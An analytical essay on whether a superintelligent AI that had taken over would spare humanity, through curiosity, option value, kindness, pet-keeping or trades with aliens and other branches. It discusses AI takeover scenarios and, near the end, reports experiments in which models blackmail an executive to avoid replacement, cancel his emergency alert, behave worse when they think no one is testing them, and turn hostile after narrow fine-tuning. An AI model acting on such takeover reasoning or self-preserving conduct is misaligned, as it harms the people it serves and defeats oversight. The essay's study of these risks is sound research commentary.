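Elon Musk gave the best-known argument that an AI would keep people because they are interesting. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said its purpose was to build a good general AI that would try to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes Musk's reasoning that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is much more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

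An AI might also study people to prepare for meeting aliens if it spread through space, since humans are the only evolved technological species it would know of. Chakrabarti therefore suggests that humanity could provide data on how evolved creatures behave in groups. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) suggests that an AI might want people in simulations of its own past, to help explain why nobody has found any aliens. This practical argument for studying people applies to more AIs than Musk's does, because even an AI that wanted only paperclips would have reason to learn how to avoid losing them to aliens.

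Moravec expected machines to take a more sentimental interest in people. In Charles Platt's 1995 interview *Superhumanism*, he said that "we are their past" and that machines would be interested in people for the same reason that people are interested in the origins of life on Earth.

Interest in the past may be less natural than it seems to people who grew up with museums. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains*, knows of only two serious traditions of studying ancient objects before modern Western archaeology. In the sixth century BC, Neo-Babylonian kings dug up ruined temples to rebuild them exactly. Some 1,500 years later, scholars in Song-dynasty China studied old bronzes to revive court rituals. Both traditions died out, and most other peoples lived beside ruins without studying them much. Landau-Taylor also doubts that wealth makes much difference,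 since a richer society doesn't necessarily spend more on any particular interest.

He is writing about human civilisations, and an AI that learned from the writings of museum-goers may have picked up their curiosity. But if most human societies didn't care to study their predecessors closely, it is hard to be confident that every sufficiently intelligent machine would.

### The value of keeping the option open

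An AI could have a reason to keep people even if it didn't know what they were good for. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty can be a reason to delay an irreversible action. Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth 10. There is a one in four chance that a plant in the valley will yield a drug worth 30, and botanists will know in a year. If a year's delay would cut the dam's value to 9, the government should wait. A quarter of the time it will keep the valley and get 30, and the rest of the time it will build the dam late and get 9, which averages 14.25. Flooding the valley now is worth 10, and preserving it for good is worth 7.5 on average.

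More generally, waiting is worthwhile if

p(V − G) > (1 − p)d

Here p is the chance that the thing turns out to be valuable, V is its value if it does, G is the gain from destroying it now, and d is the loss from delay.

An AI might lose very little by sparing humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the galaxies out of reach each year. If studying people had a one-in-a-million chance of improving the AI's use of the universe by a thousandth, the expected gain would be five times the loss from delaying its entire expansion by a year. Sparing one planet should delay that expansion by far less than a year.

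The case for keeping humans doesn't depend on specifying in advance how they would be useful, though people have tried. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* suggests that humans might notice mistakes that a superintelligence had missed. Turchin collected about 40 arguments for sparing people, in a text that he hoped future AIs would read while they were still improving themselves. One reader objected that an AI should discount arguments from someone whose life depends on winning them. Turchin replied that having a stake in the answer might help him find better arguments, and that an AI should examine them before dismissing them. He is right, but a superintelligence could presumably work out for itself whether people were worth keeping, so these texts matter mainly for weaker AIs.

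Turchin also says that people would be worth more to an AI alive than as atoms. This could easily be true without giving the AI enough reason to spare them, since it would mainly be giving up their land and sunlight.

Option value is a good argument against killing everyone right away, but it weakens with time because it applies only while the AI expects to learn something that could change its decision. Each year that the AI studied people and found no use for them, it would think it less likely that it ever would. A superintelligence might settle the question quite quickly.

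The argument also doesn't require people to stay alive, as long as the AI could bring them back. Chakrabarti nearly concedes this when he asks an AI determined to destroy the biosphere to first make sure it can restore what it destroys. Frozen embryos and brain scans would take up much less room than eight billion people and their farms.

### Whether records would be enough

Records of people would take up far less space than the people themselves. Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) estimates that a computer could encode a human brain in less than 10¹⁵ bits, and a person with a body and immediate surroundings in about 10¹⁸. Moravec imagines storing one bit in every 100 atoms. At that density, a record of every mind now alive would fit in about 37 kilograms of silicon, and a record of everyone with their bodies and surroundings in about 37 tonnes. The living population weighs around 400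 million tonnes.

Ordinary records leave out a great deal. The Song scholars had some of the vessels and partial descriptions of the ancient rites, but they had to guess how people had performed the rites. A museum in Oxford has a dodo's head and foot, and biologists have sequenced the bird's DNA, but nobody knows for certain what it sounded like.

Moravec thought superintelligent machines could fill such gaps by tracing atomic events backwards to reconstruct all of human society. This is very doubtful, because some of the information left the Earth long ago as light and heat, and no machine could catch up with it.

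An AI could avoid the problem by scanning people's brains before killing them. Alexander expects a maximally curious superintelligence to do roughly this, then use the scans to run many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. A scan would hold skills and memories that nobody had written down, but the AI would have to run it to get answers to new questions. A simulation detailed enough to answer everything the person could have answered might well be a person. If so, being scanned would be a kind of survival, though not necessarily a pleasant one. The AI would have reason to avoid that much detail if a method that used fewer resources gave the same answers.

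Simulations that need little computing power can already answer some questions about people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model imitate each of them. The imitations predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A survey covers very little of what there is to know about someone, but a superintelligence could record far more about each person than a two-hour interview does.

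Living people would be most useful for checking whether the simulations were right. If a simulation were built on a mistaken theory of human behaviour, the AI might not notice the errors unless it compared the results with real people. Weather forecasters still send up balloons for a similar reason. The need for such checks would justify keeping some people for as long as the AI was unsure of its model.

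### How many people, and for how long

An interest in human knowledge and culture probably wouldn't justify keeping all eight billion people. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is accurate to within about three percentage points, whether they come from a small country or the whole world. To sustain the sample, the AI would need enough people to avoid inbreeding. An old rule of thumb in conservation biology is that 500 breeding adults can maintain a population's genetic variety, though some biologists now think it takes at least twice as many. A few thousand people in a single enclosure might be enough.

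The best reply is that a small sample leaves out rare people and large societies. A group of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including anyone with a trait that one person in a million has. Chakrabarti argues that a few people among billions produce startling ideas or works of art, while most of the others sustain the civilisation that makes this possible. An AI also could not learn how a world of billions works by studying a small group.

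An AI might learn what it wanted to know about people from one generation. Some things take longer to observe, such as how a language changes or a religion spreads, but even a thousand years would be a short time to an AI that expected to last for billions. An AI that kept people only for data would have no reason to keep them once it had the data.

A superintelligence that kept humans out of curiosity might not treat them well. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a comparison, or keep people in tanks. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but went back to other experiments once they found out.

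Some kinds of research require leaving the subjects alone. When Jane Goodall's team gave bananas to the chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, the chimpanzees came close enough to watch but also became more aggressive. An AI that wanted to know how people behave naturally would have a reason not to interfere with them. This is the most attractive version of being kept as a specimen, but it depends on the AI being interested in natural human behaviour rather than, say, how much pain a human can bear.

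### What else could interest a curious AI

Musk's comparison of Earth with Mars considers the planets only as they are now. A superintelligence could also compare Earth with whatever it could turn Earth into. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying people, an AI might find intelligent lizards more interesting and replace us with them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that even an AI that cared about truth above everything else would kill people, because keeping humans happy, healthy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths (*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on their book's website).

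Whether a superintelligence would keep humans out of curiosity depends a lot on what curiosity means. If it means wanting as much information as possible, random noise would satisfy it better than people would. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because a reader can guess much of what comes next. Random letters carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits each, so a page of them contains more than four times as much information as a page of English.

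Schmidhuber, who expects AIs to be interested mostly in one another, has a better definition. In his theory of curiosity, the reward for an observation is how much it improves the observer's ability to compress what it has seen:

reward = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

An AI rewarded for learning new patterns would get no reward from observing noise, because noise has no pattern to learn. It would get a lot from observing people at first, since human life has many patterns, but the reward from anything falls to zero once the AI has learned all it can from it. People would stay interesting for longer than a book because they keep doing new things. But even if the AI could never finish learning from people, this reward would favor keeping them only if the AI learned more from them than it could by using the same land and energy in another way.

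Developers also don't know how to give an AI exactly the kind of curiosity they want. Alexander imagines training one by rewarding it for exploring. It digs up Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons, so it appears to have learned the right lesson. But it might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve by emptying the solar system. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* similarly argues that making an AI maximally curious would be about as hard as giving it human values, and would not protect people even if it worked.

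In July 2025 xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as evidence that xAI could not control what its AI wanted. The incident is better evidence about a badly chosen instruction than about a superintelligence's goals, but it shows that an attempt to make an AI seek the truth can fail badly.

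### Whether AI still needs human data

Some people expect that AI will always need fresh human writing because models get worse when they are trained on one another's output. In a well-known experiment published in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a new version on text the first had written, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

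This is called model collapse, and it begins with the loss of rare things. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains a certain dialect word, and each model is trained on a thousand sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences contains the word, in which case no later model can learn it.

Developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human text. In another 2024 paper, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original text and added each model's output to it, and the models did not collapse. For a simple linear model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.6, times its original level if the data accumulate.

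In 2025 researchers found ways for models to learn difficult skills with few human examples or none. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on problems whose answers a computer could check, without showing it how people solve them. Its score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. In *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent its own programming problems and check its solutions by running the code. It did better overall than comparable models that had learned from tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

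Both models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and were practising subjects in which a computer can mark the answers. Human text was still valuable for general training. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models and found in 2025 that mixing one-third AI rewordings with two-thirds ordinary web text could make training five to ten times faster, while rewordings alone gave no such benefit.

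But the human text that helped these models already exists, and an AI could keep a copy after everyone had died. Developers need new human data mostly to keep up with people, for example to learn this year's slang or what customers want to buy. An AI that had taken over would need this data only if it already had some other reason to care what people were doing.

### Succession or extinction

Some people would welcome a future in which human culture lasted and humans did not. Moravec told Platt that he didn't consider this a demise. He thought the robots would be a continuation of humanity, and would no more make it extinct than a new generation of children makes the adults extinct.

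Others have said similar things more recently. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who imagines AIs killing everyone and asks whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. It also quotes a newspaper's account of an argument between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, in which Page wanted different kinds of intelligence to compete and the best to win, and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans.

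In an interview released on 1 December 2026, Musk suggested that humans may be only the program that starts up digital superintelligence, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). But he said he was still on humanity's side and hoped that a superintelligence would protect people. He also wants to store copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, where they could survive even if humans died out. Zvi writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about human survival as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

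Moravec's comparison of robots with children leaves out that children rarely kill their parents. Children also tend to share many of their parents' values, and Moravec assumed that robots would too, because they would develop from programs that people had written. Modern AIs develop from training that nobody fully understands, so his assumption is much less safe than it seemed in 1995.

Soares wrote a parable about how little it might be worth for an AI to inherit human culture. In the parable, an AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform strange dances that satisfy drives left over from its training. The shows are so complex that no two speeches are alike, but nobody is watching and the AI feels nothing. Although human culture shaped everything in that universe, most people who hope for worthy successors would find nothing in it that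 mattered to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares would like humanity to build successors with greater minds than its own one day, once people understand how to make ones that would value other minds. If AIs turned out to be conscious and to love what people had made, someone who cares mainly about the distant future could reasonably find comfort in that, but the AIs would still have killed all humans.

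## Being kept as pets, and what kind of care an AI might have for people

An AI that was fond of people might keep them alive even after it had learned everything they knew, just as someone who loves a dog wants the dog and not a recording of it.

In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky warned that people might never get control back from computers and would then survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot, reported the remark. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though many of his colleagues thought 15 was more likely. He wanted people to solve the problem of control before they let computers run the economy or the nuclear arsenal.

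Pets don't have to be useful. Many of the horses that remained after tractors and cars took over were kept because people liked them. Being liked can be worth a lot, since Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets, roughly half a percent of the US economy.

But people are choosy about pets, keeping only a few dozen of the more than 6,000 species of mammals. Owners also decide how many animals to have and whether they breed, and American shelters put down around 600,000 unwanted cats and dogs a year. An AI that enjoyed having people around might want a few thousand of them rather than eight billion. It might also lack our reasons for liking pets. Puppies appeal to us partly because their big eyes and round faces remind us of babies, and an AI would not have evolved to look after babies.

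### Where an AI's kindness might come from

Christiano thinks an AI could easily turn out to be a little kind. He defines kindness as wanting weaker beings that already exist to get what they want, and being willing to give up something for it. Caring about what cows want would count, but enjoying the sight of them in a field would not, because a prettier imitation would do just as well.

Christiano estimates that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the wishes of weaker beings. As he understands Soares and Yudkowsky, they are about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, so he finds it strange to be so confident that AIs will be a million times less kind.

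People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, which weakens humanity as an example of kindness. Christiano answers that people kill cows for a substantial gain and wouldn't do it for a trivial one. That is probably true of most people, but then the human example is encouraging only if an AI would gain very little by killing us.

His main argument is that an AI's preferences will probably be messy. Suppose an AI has 1,000 separate preferences, and each has a one in 500 chance of including some concern for people. If the preferences are independent, the chance that at least one does is

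1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If the AI's preferences all depend on the same feature of its training, having many of them doesn't raise the chance above one in 500. Christiano recognises that the argument is stronger the less the preferences have in common. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence's preferences would have in common, so although the calculation explains his hope, it can't establish how much hope is justified.

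Humans could also be a misleading example, because any species might pick out its own quirks and treat them as normal for intelligent beings. Christiano accepts that this would be a good objection to someone who expected AIs to like art because humans do. But any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will be kind, even if the species itself is not, so humans didn't choose the question because of how they happened to turn out.

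A little kindness would probably survive training, since a preference that used a trillionth of an AI's resources would hardly affect its performance. Christiano takes more seriously the worry that an AI could lose its kindness as training continues. Evolution made our ancestors kind when they were much less capable than we are, and it has had little time to change us since. But developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so if kindness were a real handicap in that training, the AI would eventually lose it.

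At present, incentives mostly favour AI that is kind, or at least appears to be. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI companies to dog breeders, because customers want safe products and companies rush to correct a chatbot that behaves dangerously. It concedes that dogs still bite occasionally. A superintelligence would need to be much more reliable than a dog, because it could take control from people.

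Other people in the debate think Christiano and Soares focus too much on minds in general. The first superintelligence will probably descend from language models, which learn from human writing and then from rewards for being helpful. It would therefore start much closer to human attitudes than a mind picked at random. Even if its developers failed to make it serve people, it might still have some goodwill towards humans.

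An AI wouldn't learn only goodwill from human writing, however. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI that came to care about whatever it read would care about Hell as much as Heaven. They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences this way at all, and suspect doing so is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past.

### Whether human kindness was a fluke

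Soares thinks humans are kind for reasons that probably won't apply to AIs. Our kinder ancestors had more children, presumably because others trusted them and made alliances with them. But an AI might win trust in other ways, such as by keeping a reputation for honesty or making its reasoning easy to inspect. Even an AI that did adopt some of its partners' goals could do so very differently from us. It might be less patient, for example, or object to different kinds of cheating.

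He also suspects that empathy depends on how our brains work. People probably predict what others will feel with the same machinery they use for their own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain is itself unpleasant. An AI with a different design might predict someone's pain perfectly without finding the prediction unpleasant.

An AI could also start out kind and then reason itself into being unkind. Soares imagines an AI noticing that it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human who noticed this might decide to be nicer to people far away, but the AI might decide to stop being nice to anyone. He compares this to someone who loves mocking opponents but has a slight doubt about it, and who gives it up after thinking it over, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. The comparison also offers some hope, because an AI's faint concern for people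 could grow in the same way.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten things that helped make humans kind. They include our need to trade favours, our inability to keep exact accounts of who owes what, and the fact that our neighbours were usually our allies. He takes the length of the list as a sign that AIs are very unlikely to end up kind. Christiano thinks a long list makes kind AIs more likely, because a trait with ten separate causes is less of a fluke than a trait with one.

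Which of them is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose each has an even chance of having some counterpart in an AI. If kindness needs all ten, the chance of getting it is one in 1,024. If any one of them is enough, the chance of missing it is one in 1,024. Christiano thinks the causes mostly add up, which seems likelier to me than that every one was essential, 

since people who keep careful accounts or live among strangers are often kind too. He would accept odds of about 50% that an AI is slightly kind, or somewhat lower, but regards odds near zero as absurd.

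### Caring in the wrong way

Even an AI that cared about people might not do them much good. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating niceness as a single scale, on which an AI that behaved well 95% of the time could be trusted to give people a decent share of the future. They imagine an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't think this will happen, because engineers who could get that close could almost certainly have avoided the disaster, but the example shows how much one missing value could matter.

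They expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want to edit them, as people who love nature might get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children. Soares doubts that humans would simply give weaker beings what they want. He guesses that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would rather teach it the meaning of friendship.

Dogs are an example of an edited species. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) describes his two dogs, which eat well, get good healthcare and do no work. Their wolf ancestors hunted, formed packs and took risks. Domestication has been very good for dogs' numbers, since there are now hundreds of millions of them and only about a quarter of a million wolves. But it has also harmed some dogs physically, and most bulldog mothers in Britain need a Caesarean section because breeders have favoured puppies with very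 large heads.

An AI might domesticate people without violence. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that this is more likely than annihilation, and that it would probably begin with cooperation that benefits people and makes them dependent. The forum post *Are We the Wolves Now?* describes a later stage, in which an AI breeds humans selectively, at first to prevent disease. Its author wonders whether this would be bad if the new humans suffered less. They might well be happy, but that would not show whether anyone alive today would have agreed to the change.

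An AI might instead leave human nature alone and serve a distorted version of what people want. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is an AI that grants any wish within a fixed budget of energy and matter, with no safeguards. Somebody would soon wish for the end of humanity, since even if only one person in a billion were willing to, that would be about eight people. The AI could keep people apart so that their wishes couldn't hurt each other, but Yudkowsky and Soares think all but the most careful would then ruin their own minds or lives.

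In another example, the AI governs humanity for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when AI training began in earnest. If a ruler had fixed the values of the 1720s in the same way, slavery would still be legal in most of the world.

Christiano has the best reply to such examples. He argues that if people tried to help some creatures and found the creatures hated the plan, most would try something else. Helping someone usually includes respecting their independence, and an AI doesn't need a complete theory of human welfare to notice that people don't want to die. Another participant in the debate added that an AI afraid of helping in the wrong way could leave people alone.

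This deals with the wishes fairly well. An AI that wanted people to get what they want would see that granting one person's wish for extinction would defeat everybody else's. It deals less well with the frozen values, because many people in the 2020s might be glad to have their own values made permanent. Soares has a similar worry, that people might accept a series of changes, each of which seems fine at the time, and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He points out that plenty of teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power.

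In most of the examples, though, people survive in some form, even if life under the values of the 2020s, for instance, could become stifling. The examples support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that few kinds of slight care lead to a wonderful future, but they give much less reason to think that an AI with slight care would kill everyone. During his exchange with Christiano, Soares became somewhat more inclined to expect a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them, though he committed himself only to a chance of at least one in a thousand.

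An AI that did exactly what people asked would not be ideal either. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants using only the ants' own concepts. These humans never develop a theory of infectious disease, so they are helpless when a serious disease strikes. To care for people well, an AI would have to understand dangers that they can't, but it would then have to decide for itself what is good for them.

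### How current models weigh human lives

Language models provide some evidence about which attitudes AIs pick up from human writing. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), 23 models chose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1% of the time.

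To compare the value of different lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each group of people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that group. Setting two groups' curves equal gives an exchange rate between them. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model may deny favouring any country if asked outright. In a similar comparison, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and other AIs' wellbeing above some people's.

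Because the curve is logarithmic, doubling N always adds the same amount, a ln 2, so saving two people instead of one counts for as much as saving two million instead of one million. Hardly anyone would defend that view of human life, so the curve may be a better description of how GPT-4o tends to answer short questions than of any view it would stand by. A more reassuring finding was that larger models generally chose against outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, though some capable ones did not.

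In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), AI models had to choose between saving one human and saving some dogs or pigs from a sinking boat. They nearly always chose the human, even over many animals, and did so more consistently than human adults or children. Another question was whether to save a human or a chimpanzee from a disease, with the mental capacity of each varied. People consistently chose the human regardless of capacity, but the models seemed to give more weight to mental capacity than to species. If a superintelligence did the same and compared us with itself, we would fare badly.

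Models may also combine values differently from people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models' choices about which patient should receive a kidney with those of human volunteers. In several cases where considerations conflicted, most models chose the patient whom most people had passed over. Models also tended to follow a strict order of priorities, whereas people balanced them more flexibly. A superintelligence with a strict order that put human life first would not kill anyone for any amount of energy. If it put something else first, it might consider human life only when its options were equal on that higher priority.

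All these results depend on how researchers ask. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gave models 144 scenarios, in eight languages, that set a human right against something such as public safety or economic stability. The models' ratings on a numerical scale differed systematically from their open-ended answers. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, 2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off involving the AI itself, including shutdown, deletion and human oversight. A model with stable preferences should respond sensibly as the stakes rise, but only five of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

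Mikaelson's findings are hard to reconcile with the consistent preferences reported in *Utility Engineering*. One possible explanation is that a model can rank brief descriptions consistently without having a settled view of what it would give up for the outcomes described. If so, researchers can't yet use such tests to determine how much a model cares about people.

### What happens when training or circumstances change

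A small amount of further training can greatly change a model's attitudes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. None of the examples concerned the place of humans in the world, but the model began writing that AIs should enslave people. It gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the model did not become hostile.

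*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether better early training could prevent this. The researchers trained four models on different mixes of text about AI, one of which included many extra accounts of AIs behaving well. Those accounts at first reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The researchers then further trained each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned after each kind of training, and the early accounts of good behavior gave no meaningful protection. The model that had read them later recommended absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity.

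Models can also stop behaving well without any new training. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a more contrived test, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and most of the models cancelled his emergency alert in at least some runs.

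Those models are well over a year old, and the researchers designed the tests to leave few good options. It is still troubling that models trained to be kind would sometimes let a man die to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 also behaved worse when it said it believed the situation was real, blackmailing the executive in 55% of those runs, compared with 6.5% of the runs in which it said it was in a test.

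Kind answers are weaker evidence of whether an AI cares about people than hostile ones, because an indifferent AI that knew what its developers wanted to hear would give kind answers too. Suppose a caring AI gives a kind answer 99% of the time and an indifferent AI does so 95% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would be only 51% confident that the AI cared after seeing a kind answer.

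The experiments are more informative about an AI's initial goals than its eventual ones. They are evidence against treating its goals as a random draw from all possible goals, since current models have learned a great deal about human wishes and usually favour human life. They also suggest that this goodwill is easy to damage. Soares worries mostly about what happens after an AI has seized power or spent years redesigning itself, and none of these models had done either.

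### Living under a kind master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues that people would be slaves even if an AI cared for them in a way they enjoyed. Minsky said people might survive if they were lucky, but Sparrow thinks depending on such luck is itself a loss of freedom, even if they stay lucky.

He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On this view, someone dominates you if they can interfere arbitrarily in your choices, even if they never do. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces them to take account of your interests as you see them. A government can tax its citizens without dominating them if they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, remove it from power. An owner who lets a dog roam the house still dominates it, because the owner can withdraw that freedom at any time.

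An AI could ask people what they wanted and do it. Sparrow replies that people would have no way to stop it if it ignored their answer. He thinks even an AI that would never want to harm people would still dominate them as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if its design made wanting to harm them impossible, and he doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence.

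Pettit suggests testing whether people are free by asking whether they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People under a superintelligence would fail this test, because they would have reason to flatter the AI and guess at its moods, as employees do with a boss who can sack them on a whim. They would also find it harder to make long-term plans, because the AI might object.

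*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a more hopeful account of such a life. A superintelligence could control the resources of the universe and still let weaker minds make their own decisions and live with the results. It could also leave some problems unsolved so that people had challenges worth taking on. These people would be free if freedom means not being stopped from doing what you want. Sparrow would answer that the superintelligence could take that freedom away whenever it chose.

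Sparrow is right that being a pet is a poor thing to aim for, and he concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. His argument has less force once an AI is already in charge. *If you’re not supposed to end up as a pet* questions how human values could rule out becoming pets if people can make AIs that care enough to keep them that way but no more. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps accept being pets in some circumstances, so long as they see it as a threat and not a promise. If the alternative were extinction, most people would probably accept, and few dog owners think their dogs would be better off dead.

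## Whether someone else would pay for human survival

An AI with no use or affection for people might still keep them alive if someone else paid it to. In Watamu, on the coast of Kenya, a conservation group pays fishermen a small sum for sea turtles they catch by accident, then returns the turtles to the sea. This can work even if the fishermen don't care about turtles, and it doesn't require the turtles to have anything to trade. People would be in the turtles' position, since the deal would be between the AI and someone else.

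Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, lists several parties who might compensate an AI for keeping humans alive. The AI could meet aliens as it spread through space, or strike a sort of bargain with civilisations too distant to meet. It could also suspect that it was in a simulation and that whoever ran the simulation would reward it for sparing humans.

### Selling people to aliens

The AI might eventually meet another civilisation that felt sorry for species wiped out by their own machines and offered it matter or energy in exchange for the humans. If keeping people took few enough resources, even a small chance of such a trade would be reason enough to do so.

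The AI might have to wait a long time to meet aliens. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have conquered the Earth. Even if they and the AI travelled towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about 50 million years. The long wait supports Soares's expectation that the AI would store brain scans instead of living people, because scans would take up very little room.

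Some buyers might insist on people whose lives had never been interrupted, just as the group in Watamu wouldn't pay for a turtle's DNA. But the AI could grow new bodies from the scans shortly before the sale, and the buyers would have to find out whether these were the original people.

Aliens who bought humans might not treat them kindly, just as some people buy turtles to eat. Soares suspects that many aliens who wanted humans would want to alter them to suit their own tastes. A reader of Greenblatt's essay put the chance that aliens, near or distant, would give an AI even a slight reason to care about us at only 5–10%. He thought the aliens would have to mind that humans in particular were gone, even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else.

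### Bargains without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. The simplest case involves two copies of one program in separate rooms. Each can press a button that gives itself $1 or a button that gives the other copy $10. They run the same code on the same information, so they will press the same button, and each will get $10 if they are generous or $1 if they are selfish. A program that wanted money and understood its situation would have a reason to be generous, even though its choice does not affect the other copy's choice.

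The two parties needn't be identical if each can predict the other well enough. Suppose an AI wants paperclips, and a civilisation too far away to exchange signals with it wants humans to live. The civilisation works out that an AI of this kind would spare its humans only if someone elsewhere made paperclips in return, so it makes some. The AI works out that such civilisations probably exist and spares its humans, though neither ever learns whether the other kept its side.

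This works only if the AI cares about paperclips it will never see and rejects causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its own action would cause. An AI that followed that theory would have no reason to spare anyone for the sake of distant paperclips, because nothing it did could cause them to exist.

Soares thinks people who have heard of the alternatives to causal decision theory often mistakenly think they make an agent kind. An AI that used one would still cooperate only if it expected to gain. It wouldn't cooperate with a rock that had "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock would do the same thing either way. A civilisation that made paperclips for every AI, whether or not the AI spared people, would likewise give AIs no reason to spare them. To give them a reason, it would have to make paperclips only for the AIs that it predicted would spare people.

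Other humans are the most obvious candidates to offer something in exchange for human survival. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality, and the branches then stop interacting. In some branches, people might build a superintelligence that serves them and become enormously rich. Matolcsi wants those people to rescue their counterparts in other branches, perhaps by giving ten planets for every Earth spared. Both sides could gain, because people who owned whole galaxies would hardly miss ten planets, while an AI that wanted paperclips would value ten planets ten times as much as one.

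### Whether the payers could afford it

Soares doubts that there are enough successful branches. Giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that it succeeds in 20% of branches. In the same way, you might give a 50% chance that the billionth digit of pi is odd, though the digit is the same in every branch. He suspects that humanity's success or failure is already nearly settled and that we just don't know which it is. If success needed 75 lucky quantum events, each with a 50% chance, it would happen in only one branch in 4 × 10²². He reckons that the survivors could then hardly buy a single star for the others, even if they gave away everything they had.

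Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied with an argument about Soares's own birth. Quantum luck affects which child a couple conceives, so there are branches in which Soares was never born. If his life's work lowers the risk of disaster by even one part in ten billion, luck over a few decades can change the odds by at least that much, which is far more than one part in 4 × 10²². Soares agreed that 50 years of luck could well save a doomed world. But people who already know the machines are coming would have almost no surviving counterparts. Survivors whose history split from ours long ago would be more numerous, but would also have more dead worlds to rescue and less reason to think of us as themselves.

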